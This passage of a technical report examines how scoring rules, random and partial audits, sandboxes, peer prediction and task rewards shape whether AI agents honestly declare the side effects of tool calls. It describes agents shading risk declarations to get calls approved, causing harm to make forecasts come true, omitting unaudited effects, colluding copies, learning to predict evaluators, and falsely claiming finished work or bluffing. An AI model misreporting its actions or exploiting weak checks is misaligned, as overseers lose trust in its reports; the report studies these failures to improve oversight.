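Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can be strictly proper if the overseer deterministically chooses the best option. A rule that treats all outcomes alike can't even be quasi-strictly proper, but a rule that gives good outcomes higher scores can be. For example, it can give 2r − r² if the chosen method works and −r² if it fails, where r is the stated chance of success. An agent that honestly reports its estimate p expects a score of p², which is 0.25 for method A and 0.0625 for method B, so it has no reason to steer the overseer towards the worse method.

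This rule is the Brier loss with a bonus of 1 for success, since 1 − (1 − r)² = 2r − r². *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the same combination to train language models, with a reward for a correct answer plus a Brier term for the model's stated confidence. The expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true chance of being right.

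The bonus is harmless there because the model earns it for being correct, whatever confidence it states. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines a wider class of rewards in which the bonus can depend on the stated confidence, and demonstrates "confidence reward hacking" in practical datasets. The gain B in the threshold example also depends on what the agent states, because the agent collects it only if it declares a low enough risk.

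### Running disfavoured calls at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, restore strict honesty by giving up deterministic decisions. The decision-maker takes every option with some probability, including the bad ones, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option taken. If the overseer runs only 5% of the calls that it would otherwise block, it multiplies their losses by 20. The agent's expected loss from a declaration is then

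0.05 × 20 × [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)],

which is the same as if the overseer had run the call every time. An agent that believes the risk is 0.3 would now lose by saying 0.9.

Chen and colleagues assume that the forecaster has no stake in the decision apart from the score. An agent that gains B = 1 whenever the call runs would still shade its report. With w = 1, its expected payoff is 0.05 − 0.21 = −0.16 if it honestly reports 0.3, and 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 if it reports 0.2. To remove this incentive, the overseer would also have to subtract the stake, as Boutilier suggests. The expected penalty would then be 0.21 for the honest report and 0.22 for the shaded one.

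They also prove that the randomness is necessary, because a strictly proper rule exists only if every option always has some chance of being taken. As that chance shrinks, the multiplier grows, and the decision-maker's largest possible payment grows without limit.

This remedy causes real damage when the calls are destructive. Suppose an agent honestly declares a risk of 0.3 for each of 1,000 calls. The overseer would run about 50 of them purely to keep the agent's incentives right, and about 15 of those would delete shared data. Running one call in a thousand would do less damage, but the overseer would see only about one outcome per thousand calls and would have to multiply the loss for that outcome by 1,000. Training on such rare and extreme rewards would need an enormous amount of data.

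People also find it hard to carry out such a policy. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, and admit that "this is simply not credible behavior". Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they would choose each option, though the method requires them. If an overseer promised to run dangerous calls at random but never did, the outcomes of those calls would again go unobserved.

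### What a sandbox could change

A sandbox could supply the missing outcomes without causing the damage. The overseer would run every disfavoured call on a copy of the data, or in a database transaction that it then cancels, and use the result to score the declaration. Every declaration would get a score, so an agent that believed the risk was 0.3 would have a reason not to say 0.9.

Boutilier's method would then work too, because the overseer would see an outcome whatever it decided. The weight would no longer have to match B, since the agent would be penalized for inaccuracy whether or not the real call ran. A heavier weight could even make up for not knowing the stake. Suppose the overseer subtracts 1 but the agent really gains 2. If the agent believes p but reports the threshold, 0.2, it gains 1 and loses w(p − 0.2)². It comes out ahead for beliefs between 0.2 and 0.6 when w = 6.25, but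 only between 0.2 and 0.3 when w = 100.

An overseer who can try every call in a sandbox before deciding has less need of the declaration, because they can see the result. The method is more useful in training. A developer could score an agent's declarations in a sandbox, then rely on them in live systems where a trial run would be too slow or impossible. This assumes that the agent will keep declaring side effects honestly outside the sandbox. In EffectWorld, the habit of asking for confirmation transferred poorly to unfamiliar tools.

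The sandbox also has to behave like the live system, because an agent trained this way learns to predict what happens in the sandbox. If the sandbox missed a third of the deletions that would happen in the live system, the agent would score best by stating a risk of 0.2 when the real risk was 0.3, and the overseer would allow the call.

### Decision scoring rules

An agent usually chooses which call to propose as well as describing it, so scoring only the accuracy of its description also affects its choice. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. The decision-maker follows the recommendation and sees only the result of that action.

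They show that if the decision-maker rewards the expert by a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, the score can favor a bad action over the best one. If the best action has m equally likely outcomes, an honest prediction about it earns 1/m on average, while an honest prediction about an action that is certain to end badly earns 1. For an agent, a repair with a 50% chance of working would earn 0.5, while a command that was sure to wipe the folder would earn 1. The agent would describe the command honestly and accurately, but the score would have led it to propose the wrong call. Raising the weight on accuracy, as in the sandbox example, makes this worse.

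Their solution is to give the expert shares in the decision-maker's project, which pay more when the result is better. In a simple version for positive values, the expert states the expected value m̂ of its recommendation and receives

m̂·v − ½m̂²,

where v is the value of the actual result. This is like buying m̂ shares at a price that rises with each one. The expert does best by buying until the price reaches what a share is really worth, which reveals its estimate. If the true expected value is m, honesty earns ½m² on average. A call worth 0.8 therefore earns 0.32 and a call worth 0.5 earns 0.125. Recommending the poorer call and claiming it was worth 0.8 would earn only 0.08.

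Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that strictly rewards a single expert for the best recommendation can also strictly reward an honest estimate of its overall value, but not of the probability of any particular outcome, except in special cases such as when only two outcomes are possible. This is a serious limit for declarations because an overseer wants to know whether the call will delete data, email people or spend money, not just its overall value. The method also requires the overseer to value every outcome in advance, including kinds of damage it may not have thought of.

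We can avoid part of the problem by having one model choose the call and another, with no stake in the task, forecast its effects. Hudson shows that two forecasters work better still if each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. Suppose both believe the risk is 0.3, but one reports 0.2 and the call runs. The forecaster that understated the risk has an expected loss of 0.22, against 0.21 for the other, so it ends up 0.01 behind. Neither forecaster can benefit by steering the overseer towards a more predictable call, because that would raise both scores equally.

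With this scheme, the overseer can always take the option it prefers and get an honest forecast of all that option's outcomes. In one version, the overseer acts on the more favourable of the two forecasts, which would be risky with destructive calls, but with two forecasters it can usually use their average instead. Hudson also allows the overseer to randomise only among options it would accept. It then never has to run a catastrophic call, but it has no guarantee of honest forecasts for the options it excludes.

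Hudson's proofs assume that both forecasters know the same facts, and the experiments used a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained only for accuracy learned to steer decisions towards predictable outcomes, and the benefit to the user stopped rising early, while it kept rising with competing forecasts. The method still doesn't cancel a forecaster's stake in the task itself, so a forecaster that gained 1 whenever the call ran would give up 0.01 of its score to get the call run.

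### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

An agent's declaration can change the outcome of a call even when the overseer doesn't block it. For example, an overseer who reads a high estimate might warn colleagues, who then move their files out of the way. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is made. If f(r) is the probability that results from forecasting r, an honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(r) = r.

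Suppose that without any warning the risk of losing shared data is 0.3, and that saying r reduces it to

f(r) = 0.3 − 0.5r.

The fixed point is 0.2, because if the agent reports a risk of 0.2, the overseer takes precautions that bring the risk to 0.2. But the agent's expected Brier loss from reporting r is 2r² − 1.1r + 0.3, which is lowest at r = 0.275. Reporting 0.275 lowers the actual risk to 0.1625, so the report is about 11 percentage points too high. The agent's expected loss is then 0.149, compared with 0.16 for the honest report. Exaggerating lowers the expected loss because the extra precautions make the deletion rarer and therefore easier to predict.

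Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the normal case. Under mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. For the Brier score with two outcomes, they also limit how large the error can be:

|r − f(r)| ≤ L·|r − ½|,

where L is the most that the real probability can move for each unit of change in the forecast. In the example, L is 0.5 and the limit is 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.1125, exactly the size of the error. The less influence a declaration has, the closer to honest the best-scoring one will be. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

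When there are two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the overseer likes. But such a rule penalizes the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might learn to forecast well only in part of the range. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes, and a declaration that covers three separate effects has eight.

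Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing the training instead. The developer collects outcomes that followed earlier forecasts, treats them as fixed, and trains the model to match them, so the model gets no credit for influencing them. In the example, a model that started with a forecast of 0.3 would be trained to match the real rate of 0.15. Its next forecasts would be 0.225 and then 0.1875, approaching the honest answer of 0.2. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final score doesn't have this protection, because the forecast's influence on the outcome is part of what earns the reward.

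*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter this kind of manipulation. It constructs a simple class of rules that does, in a model where the overseer can audit forecasts.

### Acting to make a declaration come true

An agent that holds tools can also change the outcome directly, after it has made its declaration. Suppose it has said r and the call is about to leave the shared data intact. Its Brier loss would be r². If it deletes the data itself, its loss is (1 − r)², so it gains

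r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1.

An agent that declared a 90% risk would gain 0.8 by making the deletion happen. Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied this problem in markets where people bet on events (*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, 2009). As Chen and Kash describe it, employees who bet on the launch date of their company's product may be able to delay the launch. Shi, Conitzer and Guo derived scoring rules that give participants no reason to do so.

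If the overseer uses the Brier loss with weight w, it can add a fixed penalty of at least w whenever the harmful effect occurs, whatever the agent declared. The agent then never gains by causing the harm. The penalty doesn't distort the declaration, because its expected size depends on how likely the harm is, not on what the agent declares. It does make running the call less attractive, so an overseer who also used a threshold would have to recalculate the loss weight.

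With requested effects, the same pressure can be useful. An agent that has declared a 90% chance that a meeting will be cancelled has a reason to make sure it is. An agent that has declared a low risk of data loss also gains if no data is lost, so it might take a backup first. But it could also let the call delete a folder and then quietly restore it. The overseer would miss this without a new snapshot for each call.

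## Auditing only some declarations, with an imperfect checker

Proper scoring rules score a declaration against a known outcome, but an overseer whose agents make thousands of calls a day may not be able to check every call fully. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the similar problem of how to keep someone's reports honest when checking them is expensive.

### Costly state verification

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a firm that raises money from an outside investor. Only the firm learns what its project earned. An audit would reveal the figure without error, but it is costly, so the two sides agree in advance when to audit and how much the firm will pay the investor.

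In the best contract without random audits, the firm pays a fixed amount when the project does well, and nobody audits it. When the project does badly, the firm asks to pay less and is audited. The audited claims are therefore the ones that would reduce the firm's payment, which it would be tempted to make falsely.

Townsend also showed that random audits can save money. In an example with two possible returns, auditing slightly fewer than all of the low reports still deters the firm from lying. With harsh enough penalties, audits could become very rare. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026), Border and Sobel later worked out payments and audit probabilities together to deter people from under-reporting their wealth.

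The parts of the model correspond to tool calls as follows:

| Townsend's model | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| Firm that knows its return | Agent with grounds to expect certain effects |
| Reported return | Declaration |
| Audit | Comparing the declaration with a state diff |
| Cost of the audit | Snapshots, locked tables, staff time |
| Agreed payment | Reward or penalty |

Townsend's model doesn't fit this setting exactly. The firm knows its return, whereas an agent can only forecast the side effects it declares. The model also assumes perfect audits, but state diffs miss some side effects.

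### How often to audit

Suppose an agent gains G from a false declaration, perhaps because the overseer then approves a call that it would otherwise block. The overseer audits each declaration with probability a. An audit catches a false declaration with probability d and wrongly flags an honest one with probability f. Every flag carries a penalty F. The agent's expected payoffs are

honest declaration: −a·f·F

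false declaration: G − a·d·F

so honesty pays at least as well when

a(d − f)F ≥ G.

With G = 1, F = 10, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the overseer has to audit at least 1 / (0.75 × 10), or about 13.3%, of declarations.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give an equivalent condition for people deciding whether to break a law. Only the difference between d and f matters, so a wrongful flag weakens the incentive as much as a missed falsehood does. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) likewise note that standard theory treats convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty as equally bad for deterrence. Wrongful penalties also discourage people from useful activities that might get them punished by mistake. An agent could similarly learn to avoid useful calls.

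Some effects are much harder to observe than others. The table keeps the other numbers fixed and lowers d:

| Chance of catching a falsehood (d) | Lowest audit rate that works | Average penalty on an honest declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.3% | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 22.2% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 50.0% | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 100.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | None | – |

At d = 0.10, auditing every declaration is enough only if the overseer also doubles the penalty. At d = 0.05, the checker flags honest and false declarations equally often, so no penalty can help.

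A heavier penalty can replace some of the audits, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968. If F rises from 10 to 100, the overseer in the first row needs to audit only 1.3% of declarations. But raising F doesn't reduce the average penalty on an honest declaration. At the lowest audit rate that works, that average is fG / (d − f), which doesn't depend on F and falls only if the checker improves.

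If every false declaration received the maximum penalty, an agent that is already hiding one email would face no extra penalty for hiding a deletion too. Polinsky and Shavell explain that penalties need to rise with the harm to steer people away from the worse of two offences.

Published results give some idea of realistic values for d and f. FaithDetector, a program that checks coding agents' reports, caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful ones. With those values, the lowest workable audit rate would be about 12%. Other checkers may wrongly flag honest agents more often. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) asked language models to judge from a verified record whether a source of rewards was reporting honestly. The models caught the false reporters but also judged some honest ones to be dishonest, for irrelevant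 reasons such as the wording of the question. The three models tested had to answer in a single step and might have done better if they could have reasoned first.

Even a small f can make a large share of flags wrong when most declarations are honest. If 5% of declarations are false and a checker has d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, 54% of its flags will be on honest declarations. An overseer should therefore recheck a flagged declaration before concluding that the agent lied.

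### Which declarations to audit

The calculation so far assumes the chance of an audit doesn't depend on what the agent says. An overseer with a limited budget might prefer to check the effects the agent declares, since those are easy to look up. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* explains why this encourages omission.

In that study, a model answers a question and rates how much each part of the input influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. A verifier tests some of the ratings by altering that part and checking whether the answer changes. It can run k tests across the m parts, and the most natural rule is to concentrate them on the parts with the highest ratings. Each test uses only a few trials, so even an accurate rating loses some points to chance, while a rating of zero loses none because it isn't tested.

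A simulated agent that maximised its expected score under this rule gave a rating of zero to 36.9% of the factors that it should have reported. Adding a bonus for each reported factor made it claim influences that didn't exist. The remedy was to reserve a share α of the tests for parts chosen without regard to the ratings. If p_j is the rating of part j, its expected number of tests is then

α·k/m + (1 − α)·k·p_j / (sum of all the ratings).

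With α = 0.1, the simulated agent reported about 98% of factors truthfully. Five commercial models also switched between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully when the researchers showed them the payoff of each choice. They were much less likely to find the best choice when given only a description of the audit rule.

The same problem would arise with the cancelled meeting if the overseer checked only declared effects. The agent would risk a wrongful flag if it declared the emails but would risk nothing if it left them out. A full state diff avoids this problem within the systems it covers. An overseer who can make only partial checks should include some systems that the declaration doesn't mention.

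Audit rates can still depend on the declaration, as long as claims that benefit the agent get more scrutiny. Townsend's contract gives more scrutiny to reports of low returns. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) proposes something similar for people who report their own competence. Anyone who claims less than a set level receives that level without an audit, and above it the chance of an audit rises with the claim. For tool calls, the claim that benefits the agent is usually that little will change, so the most harmless-sounding declarations need the most audits.

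### Penalties as training signals

A model's "penalty" is a low score in training, which makes the behaviour that led to it less common. This is only partly analogous to a fine, since the model loses no money, but the audit condition still shows which kind of declaration training will tend to reinforce.

Training reinforces every false declaration that goes unpunished. At an audit rate of 13.3% with d = 0.8, about 89% of false declarations go unpunished, and the model has to learn from occasional large penalties that the gains from the rest don't make up for them. The model also learns nothing from penalties about a kind of false declaration that it never tries during training.

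The larger difference appears after training, when there is usually no penalty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this point by comparing training with an auction. A well-designed auction gets bidders to reveal what an object is worth to them, but the auctioneer has to hand over the object every time. A developer wants an agent that will answer honestly even when its answer earns nothing.

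### What rewarding true answers can teach

Friedl and colleagues study how to train a capable AI system to report what it knows, including "latent" facts, which its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021.

Suppose a question asks for the value of a variable Y. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if the agent considers no other value more likely, which means that for every possible value ŷ,

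Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o),

where Pr_A stands for the agent's beliefs and o for what it has observed.

"Truthful" in this sense means the same as "accurate" in this report, but "honest" has a slightly different meaning. In one of their examples, a football referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their correct reports and makes a bad offside decision. He is honest by their definition because he says what he believes, but not by the standard this report uses for tool calls, because he had good grounds for a different decision.

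Their definition also covers only best guesses. An agent that thinks a call has a 30% chance of deleting shared data would count as honest if it said the call won't delete anything. An overseer who worries about unlikely disasters should ask for the probability instead.

The paper shows that developers can reward honesty without knowing what the agent believes. Suppose an infallible video review checks all of a referee's calls, and he earns a reward for each correct one. He does best by always making the call he thinks is most likely to be right, so all his calls will be honest, though some will be wrong. This can still work if the review makes random mistakes that the referee can't predict.

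Mistakes that the agent can learn to predict are more damaging. The first of two theorems about them shows that if the evaluator makes such mistakes during training, any agent that earns the highest possible reward must give the answer the evaluator will mark as correct, even when the agent believes something else. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an "evaluation simulator".

The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An agent that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to say what the evaluator will accept then earn identical rewards throughout training. If the training method does not favour one equally capable agent over another, it may produce either. So feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

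This shows that training can fail, but not how often. It also doesn't rule out methods that use information from inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching. They assume throughout that the agent and its developers think about the world in terms of the same variables. The first theorem, but not the second, also requires that the agent's answer affect only its reward. A declaration that decides whether a call runs breaks that condition, so the first theorem doesn't strictly apply to approval prompts.

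### Effects that a state diff can't settle

A state diff can be used to check declarations about some effects. If it covers the calendar and the mail server, it can show whether the call deleted the event and whether it sent six emails. Rewarding accurate declarations about these effects also rewards honest ones.

Other effects leave no record that the overseer can read. When the PDF tool uploads a confidential contract to an outside service, for example, a diff of the user's machine can't show whether the service kept a copy. A checker that assumes unrecorded effects didn't happen makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict.

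An average detection rate can hide the kinds of side effect that a checker misses. Suppose a checker catches every false declaration about databases and none about outgoing mail, and that mail accounts for a fifth of cases. Its average detection rate d is 0.8, which makes an audit rate of 13.3% appear sufficient. But an agent that can distinguish the two kinds will describe its effects on databases honestly and always misdescribe the mail it sends. The overseer therefore has to apply the audit condition to each kind of effect separately.

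Recording unobservable effects as indeterminate keeps such mistakes out of the score, but it doesn't remove the problem in the second theorem. An agent trained only on recorded effects may learn to declare what it expects to happen, or what it expects the diff to show. The difference would appear only on systems that the overseer can't fully observe.

Developers could look for this difference by telling an agent that they will check only the calendar, while secretly logging outgoing mail. If the agent stops declaring its emails, it has probably learned to predict the checker. An agent that suspects a test might keep declaring them, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

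### Scoring declarations against each other

When no record exists, an overseer can compare one agent's declaration with another's. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a method for this called peer prediction, which rewards people according to how well their reports help predict someone else's.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models. One model, the source, gives an answer. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely a third model, the target, is to give the answer it gave, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is

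log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

Suppose two agents separately study a calendar tool and judge whether it emails attendees. The two judgments are equally likely beforehand, and the agents agree 80% of the time. If the source reports its judgment honestly and the target agrees, the source scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the target disagrees, it scores log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. An honest source averages 0.19, and a source that reports the opposite of its judgment averages −0.64, as long as the target is honest and the expert expects honesty.

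Qiu and colleagues assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. They show that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by being the only one to change its strategy, and that no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. They can relax the assumption of shared beliefs if the group is large and varied enough.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes two weak points of the original method. The participants' information has to be related, because otherwise a fixed answer does at least as well as an honest one. Uninformative equilibria, in which everyone gives an answer that reveals nothing, can also score as well as honesty. The version that Qiu and colleagues use avoids the second problem by giving such answers a score of zero. But if both agents always reversed their judgments, and the expert knew it, they would still score 0.19.

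Peer prediction also rewards agents for reporting what their evidence suggests, whether or not it is true. If several agents read the same false description of the PDF tool, they will all honestly declare that the file stays on the user's machine, and all score well.

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

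Peer prediction was also better than judges at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the models were much larger than the evaluator. Judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the evaluator. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms the expert's predictions more and earns a lower score.

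These tests used exam-style questions and fairly old models, and the results varied by subject. Across topics in mathematics, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80, but for general knowledge it was −0.56. Declaring what a particular program will do may depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, so peer prediction could work poorly for it.

### Copies of one model

The theory covers the case where one participant changes its strategy and the others don't. Agents in a company's system are often copies of one model, and training changes all the copies at once. If they drift towards the same false answer, each one's answer still helps predict the others'.

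Qiu and colleagues tested part of this with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, instructing some of them to deceive. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored better when they were at least two of the four. With a much smaller expert, honest copies kept their advantage when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The paper's theorems don't cover collusion, which Qiu and colleagues leave as an open problem.

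Copies can also make the same mistake without coordinating, and so can different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or related. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Adding models therefore helps less than it might seem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

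Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the causes of such failures. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each model accepts 10% of false claims, 1% of false claims will get past both models if their errors are independent, and 4.2% will if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this share only to 3.3%, while halving each model's error rate and keeping ρ at 0.36 lowers it to about 2%.

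Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average correlations, for models from the same family and from different families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. An overseer choosing a second model to compare declarations with should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

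They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without any record of the truth. The overseer asks two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "this call will email someone" and "this call will email no one". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But the check misses consistent mistakes. Two agents that trusted the PDF tool's description would both accept that the contract stays on the user's machine and reject the opposite, so the overseer would not detect their error.

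## How rewards for finished tasks can teach false reports

Scoring rules, audits and peer prediction are designed to reward honest reports. But developers mostly train agents to finish tasks, and the reward for finishing also shapes the agents' reports, because each report is part of the run being rewarded.

### One reward for the whole run

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. One widely used method, GRPO, samples a group of runs on the same task and compares each run's reward R with the group's average:

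advantage of a run = R − average R of the group.

(The standard version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) If the advantage is positive, training makes everything the model wrote in that run more likely, including its reasoning, tool calls and final report. The same advantage applies to all of it, so training reinforces a false sentence in a successful run as much as the good work around it.

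For tasks that involve tool calls, the reward often depends only on the final state of the environment. When it does, two runs that end in the same state earn the same reward, whatever the agent reports.

In a November 2026 example from *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Codex build practice environments for training smaller models. In one environment, a model has to deliver audio clips through an approved route and accurately report the delivery's status. In two recorded runs, the model tried to deliver the clips to a download tray before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. The model apologised for the error in one run, but in the other it claimed that it had delivered the clips to the tray. In both runs, it later obtained permission, delivered the clips to the right place and received full reward. The grading program checked which clips arrived,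 whether the delivery was approved and whether anything else had changed, but it did not check the trace or the replies.

This reward doesn't depend on honesty, so it doesn't directly favor false replies over true ones. In the recorded batches of this task, every run earned full reward, so every advantage was zero and the model had nothing to learn from either reply. In a batch with some failures, training would reinforce the replies from successful runs, whether true or false. False claims could still spread if they happened to be more common in successful runs than in failed ones, because the reward doesn't penalize them.

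Huang and colleagues' system adds a reviewer that looks for such gaps in the grading programs. In a task about archiving files before deleting them, the first grading program accepted a run that made an extra, unrequested archive. The revised program compares the complete file system with the expected one and also reads the action history. This catches unrequested effects and steps in the wrong order, but the checks they describe don't cover what the agent said about its actions.

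### Rewards that penalise honesty

A false report can earn a higher reward than an honest one if it impresses the grader. Suppose an agent leaves the same work unfinished in eight runs. In four, it claims the work is complete and scores 1. In the other four, it admits the work is unfinished and scores 0.6. The average is 0.8, so the false reports have an advantage of +0.2 and the honest ones −0.2, which directly trains the agent to make the false claim.

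Graders can accept a false report even when the evidence against it is available. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source data show 78%. The report passes a check that the file exists, and it can also pass review by a language model that judges the work as a whole.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that rewards for finished tasks may explain why agents claim to have read files they never opened. As tasks get harder, doing the work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it still takes little. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. It also reports that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.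 But the paper didn't test whether rewards caused the false claims it measured.

It also offers a second explanation, which doesn't require the grader to make a mistake. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports, then doing the work and claiming to have done it are always rewarded together. The model could learn to do either, and the difference would appear only later, on harder tasks.

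Some rewards simply leave out the case where honesty matters most. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents on tasks that include some they can't complete. An agent that completes its task can earn up to 1, and any other agent earns at most

0.3 × (required actions taken / required actions in total).

The reward formula doesn't depend on the agent's report. An agent that correctly stops and explains that a task is impossible earns no more than one that takes the same actions and reports success. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim the reward taught their agents when to stop.

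A developer can test which kind of reward a grader gives. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* suggests giving the grader three reports on the same record of work: an accurate one, an overstated one and one that hedges too much. The task score should be the same for all three, and a separate report score should be highest for the accurate one.

An agent's reasoning is less useful for finding the cause of a false report. According to the Alignment Forum post *why do models task game*, agents that misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive, and may only write that they will now summarise what they did. This is consistent with a habit that training has reinforced, but it doesn't rule out intent to deceive.

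### A threshold for bluffing

Even a reward based on a strict checker can teach false claims if the checker can verify only one of two answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies this with a model that must judge whether a Python function is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. Or it can answer "correct", which tests can't confirm because they may have missed a bug. If "correct" is rewarded whenever the tests find nothing, the model is always rewarded for 'calling a buggy function correct when the tests miss the bug, which the paper calls a bluff.

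When an agent reports a side effect, it can point to a log entry that a program can look up. A claim that nothing else changed is much harder to confirm, because no set of records covers everything.

Let b be the payment for a bluff, r the payment for a confirmed bug, and p the chance that the model's evidence is valid when it reports one. An honest attempt then earns pr on average. In a group of n runs with k bluffs, the average reward is (k·b + (n − k)·pr) / n. Subtracting this from each payment gives the expected advantages:

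bluff: ((n − k)/n) · (b − pr)

attempt: (k/n) · (pr − b)

One is positive exactly when the other is negative, so training favours honest attempts when

pr/b > 1.

With r = 1 and b = 0.5, a model learns to look for bugs if it finds a valid failing input 60% of the time (0.6/0.5 = 1.2), but learns to bluff if it finds one 40% of the time (0.4/0.5 = 0.8).

The real condition is more complicated because some programs are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training the model to say so also makes it more likely to say so about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

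p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where p̃ is the success rate on buggy programs that still draw both answers, and κ measures the pull from the correct ones. This pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs. A run just above the simple threshold therefore becomes less honest before it recovers. In one test, the researchers trained a model only on buggy programs, and the dip disappeared. But by step 30 the model was calling every correct program buggy.

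Rewarding reports of bugs too heavily causes a similar problem. When pr/b was 2, two code models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 steps, close to where they had started, but when it was 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. An overseer who heavily rewards every reported side effect should expect some invented ones, unless the overseer can use the records to refute them.

### Generous first, then strict

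Below the threshold, honesty can still survive if the model improves quickly enough. The checker rewards only valid evidence, so training raises p, and pr may overtake b before honest attempts disappear. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the loss of honest attempts.

To test the idea, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Most of these tests used logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They measured honesty as the share of false conclusions that the model identified as false, and counted a run as surviving if it ended at 60% or more and as collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived and two ended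 in between.

They propose starting with a reward ratio r/b comfortably above the threshold, letting the model improve, and cutting the ratio only once the model's higher success rate p keeps pr/b above 1. On the harder puzzles, they first trained a model with reward only for valid evidence, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then set r/b to 1.39, which put pr/b at 1.07 for the improved model and 0.92 for the original. Over three runs each, the improved model never fell below 67% honesty and ended at 78–82%, while the original fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

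Across seven combinations of model and task, no run above the threshold ended in collapse. One of the seven reversed the roles by making "I don't know" the answer with the guaranteed reward. In it, a model answered school mathematics questions and earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if λ is below p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. For this model, that limit is about 2.3. In two runs with a much heavier penalty, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the questions. So a developer who rewards agents too much for reporting uncertainty may teach them to say they don't know when they do.

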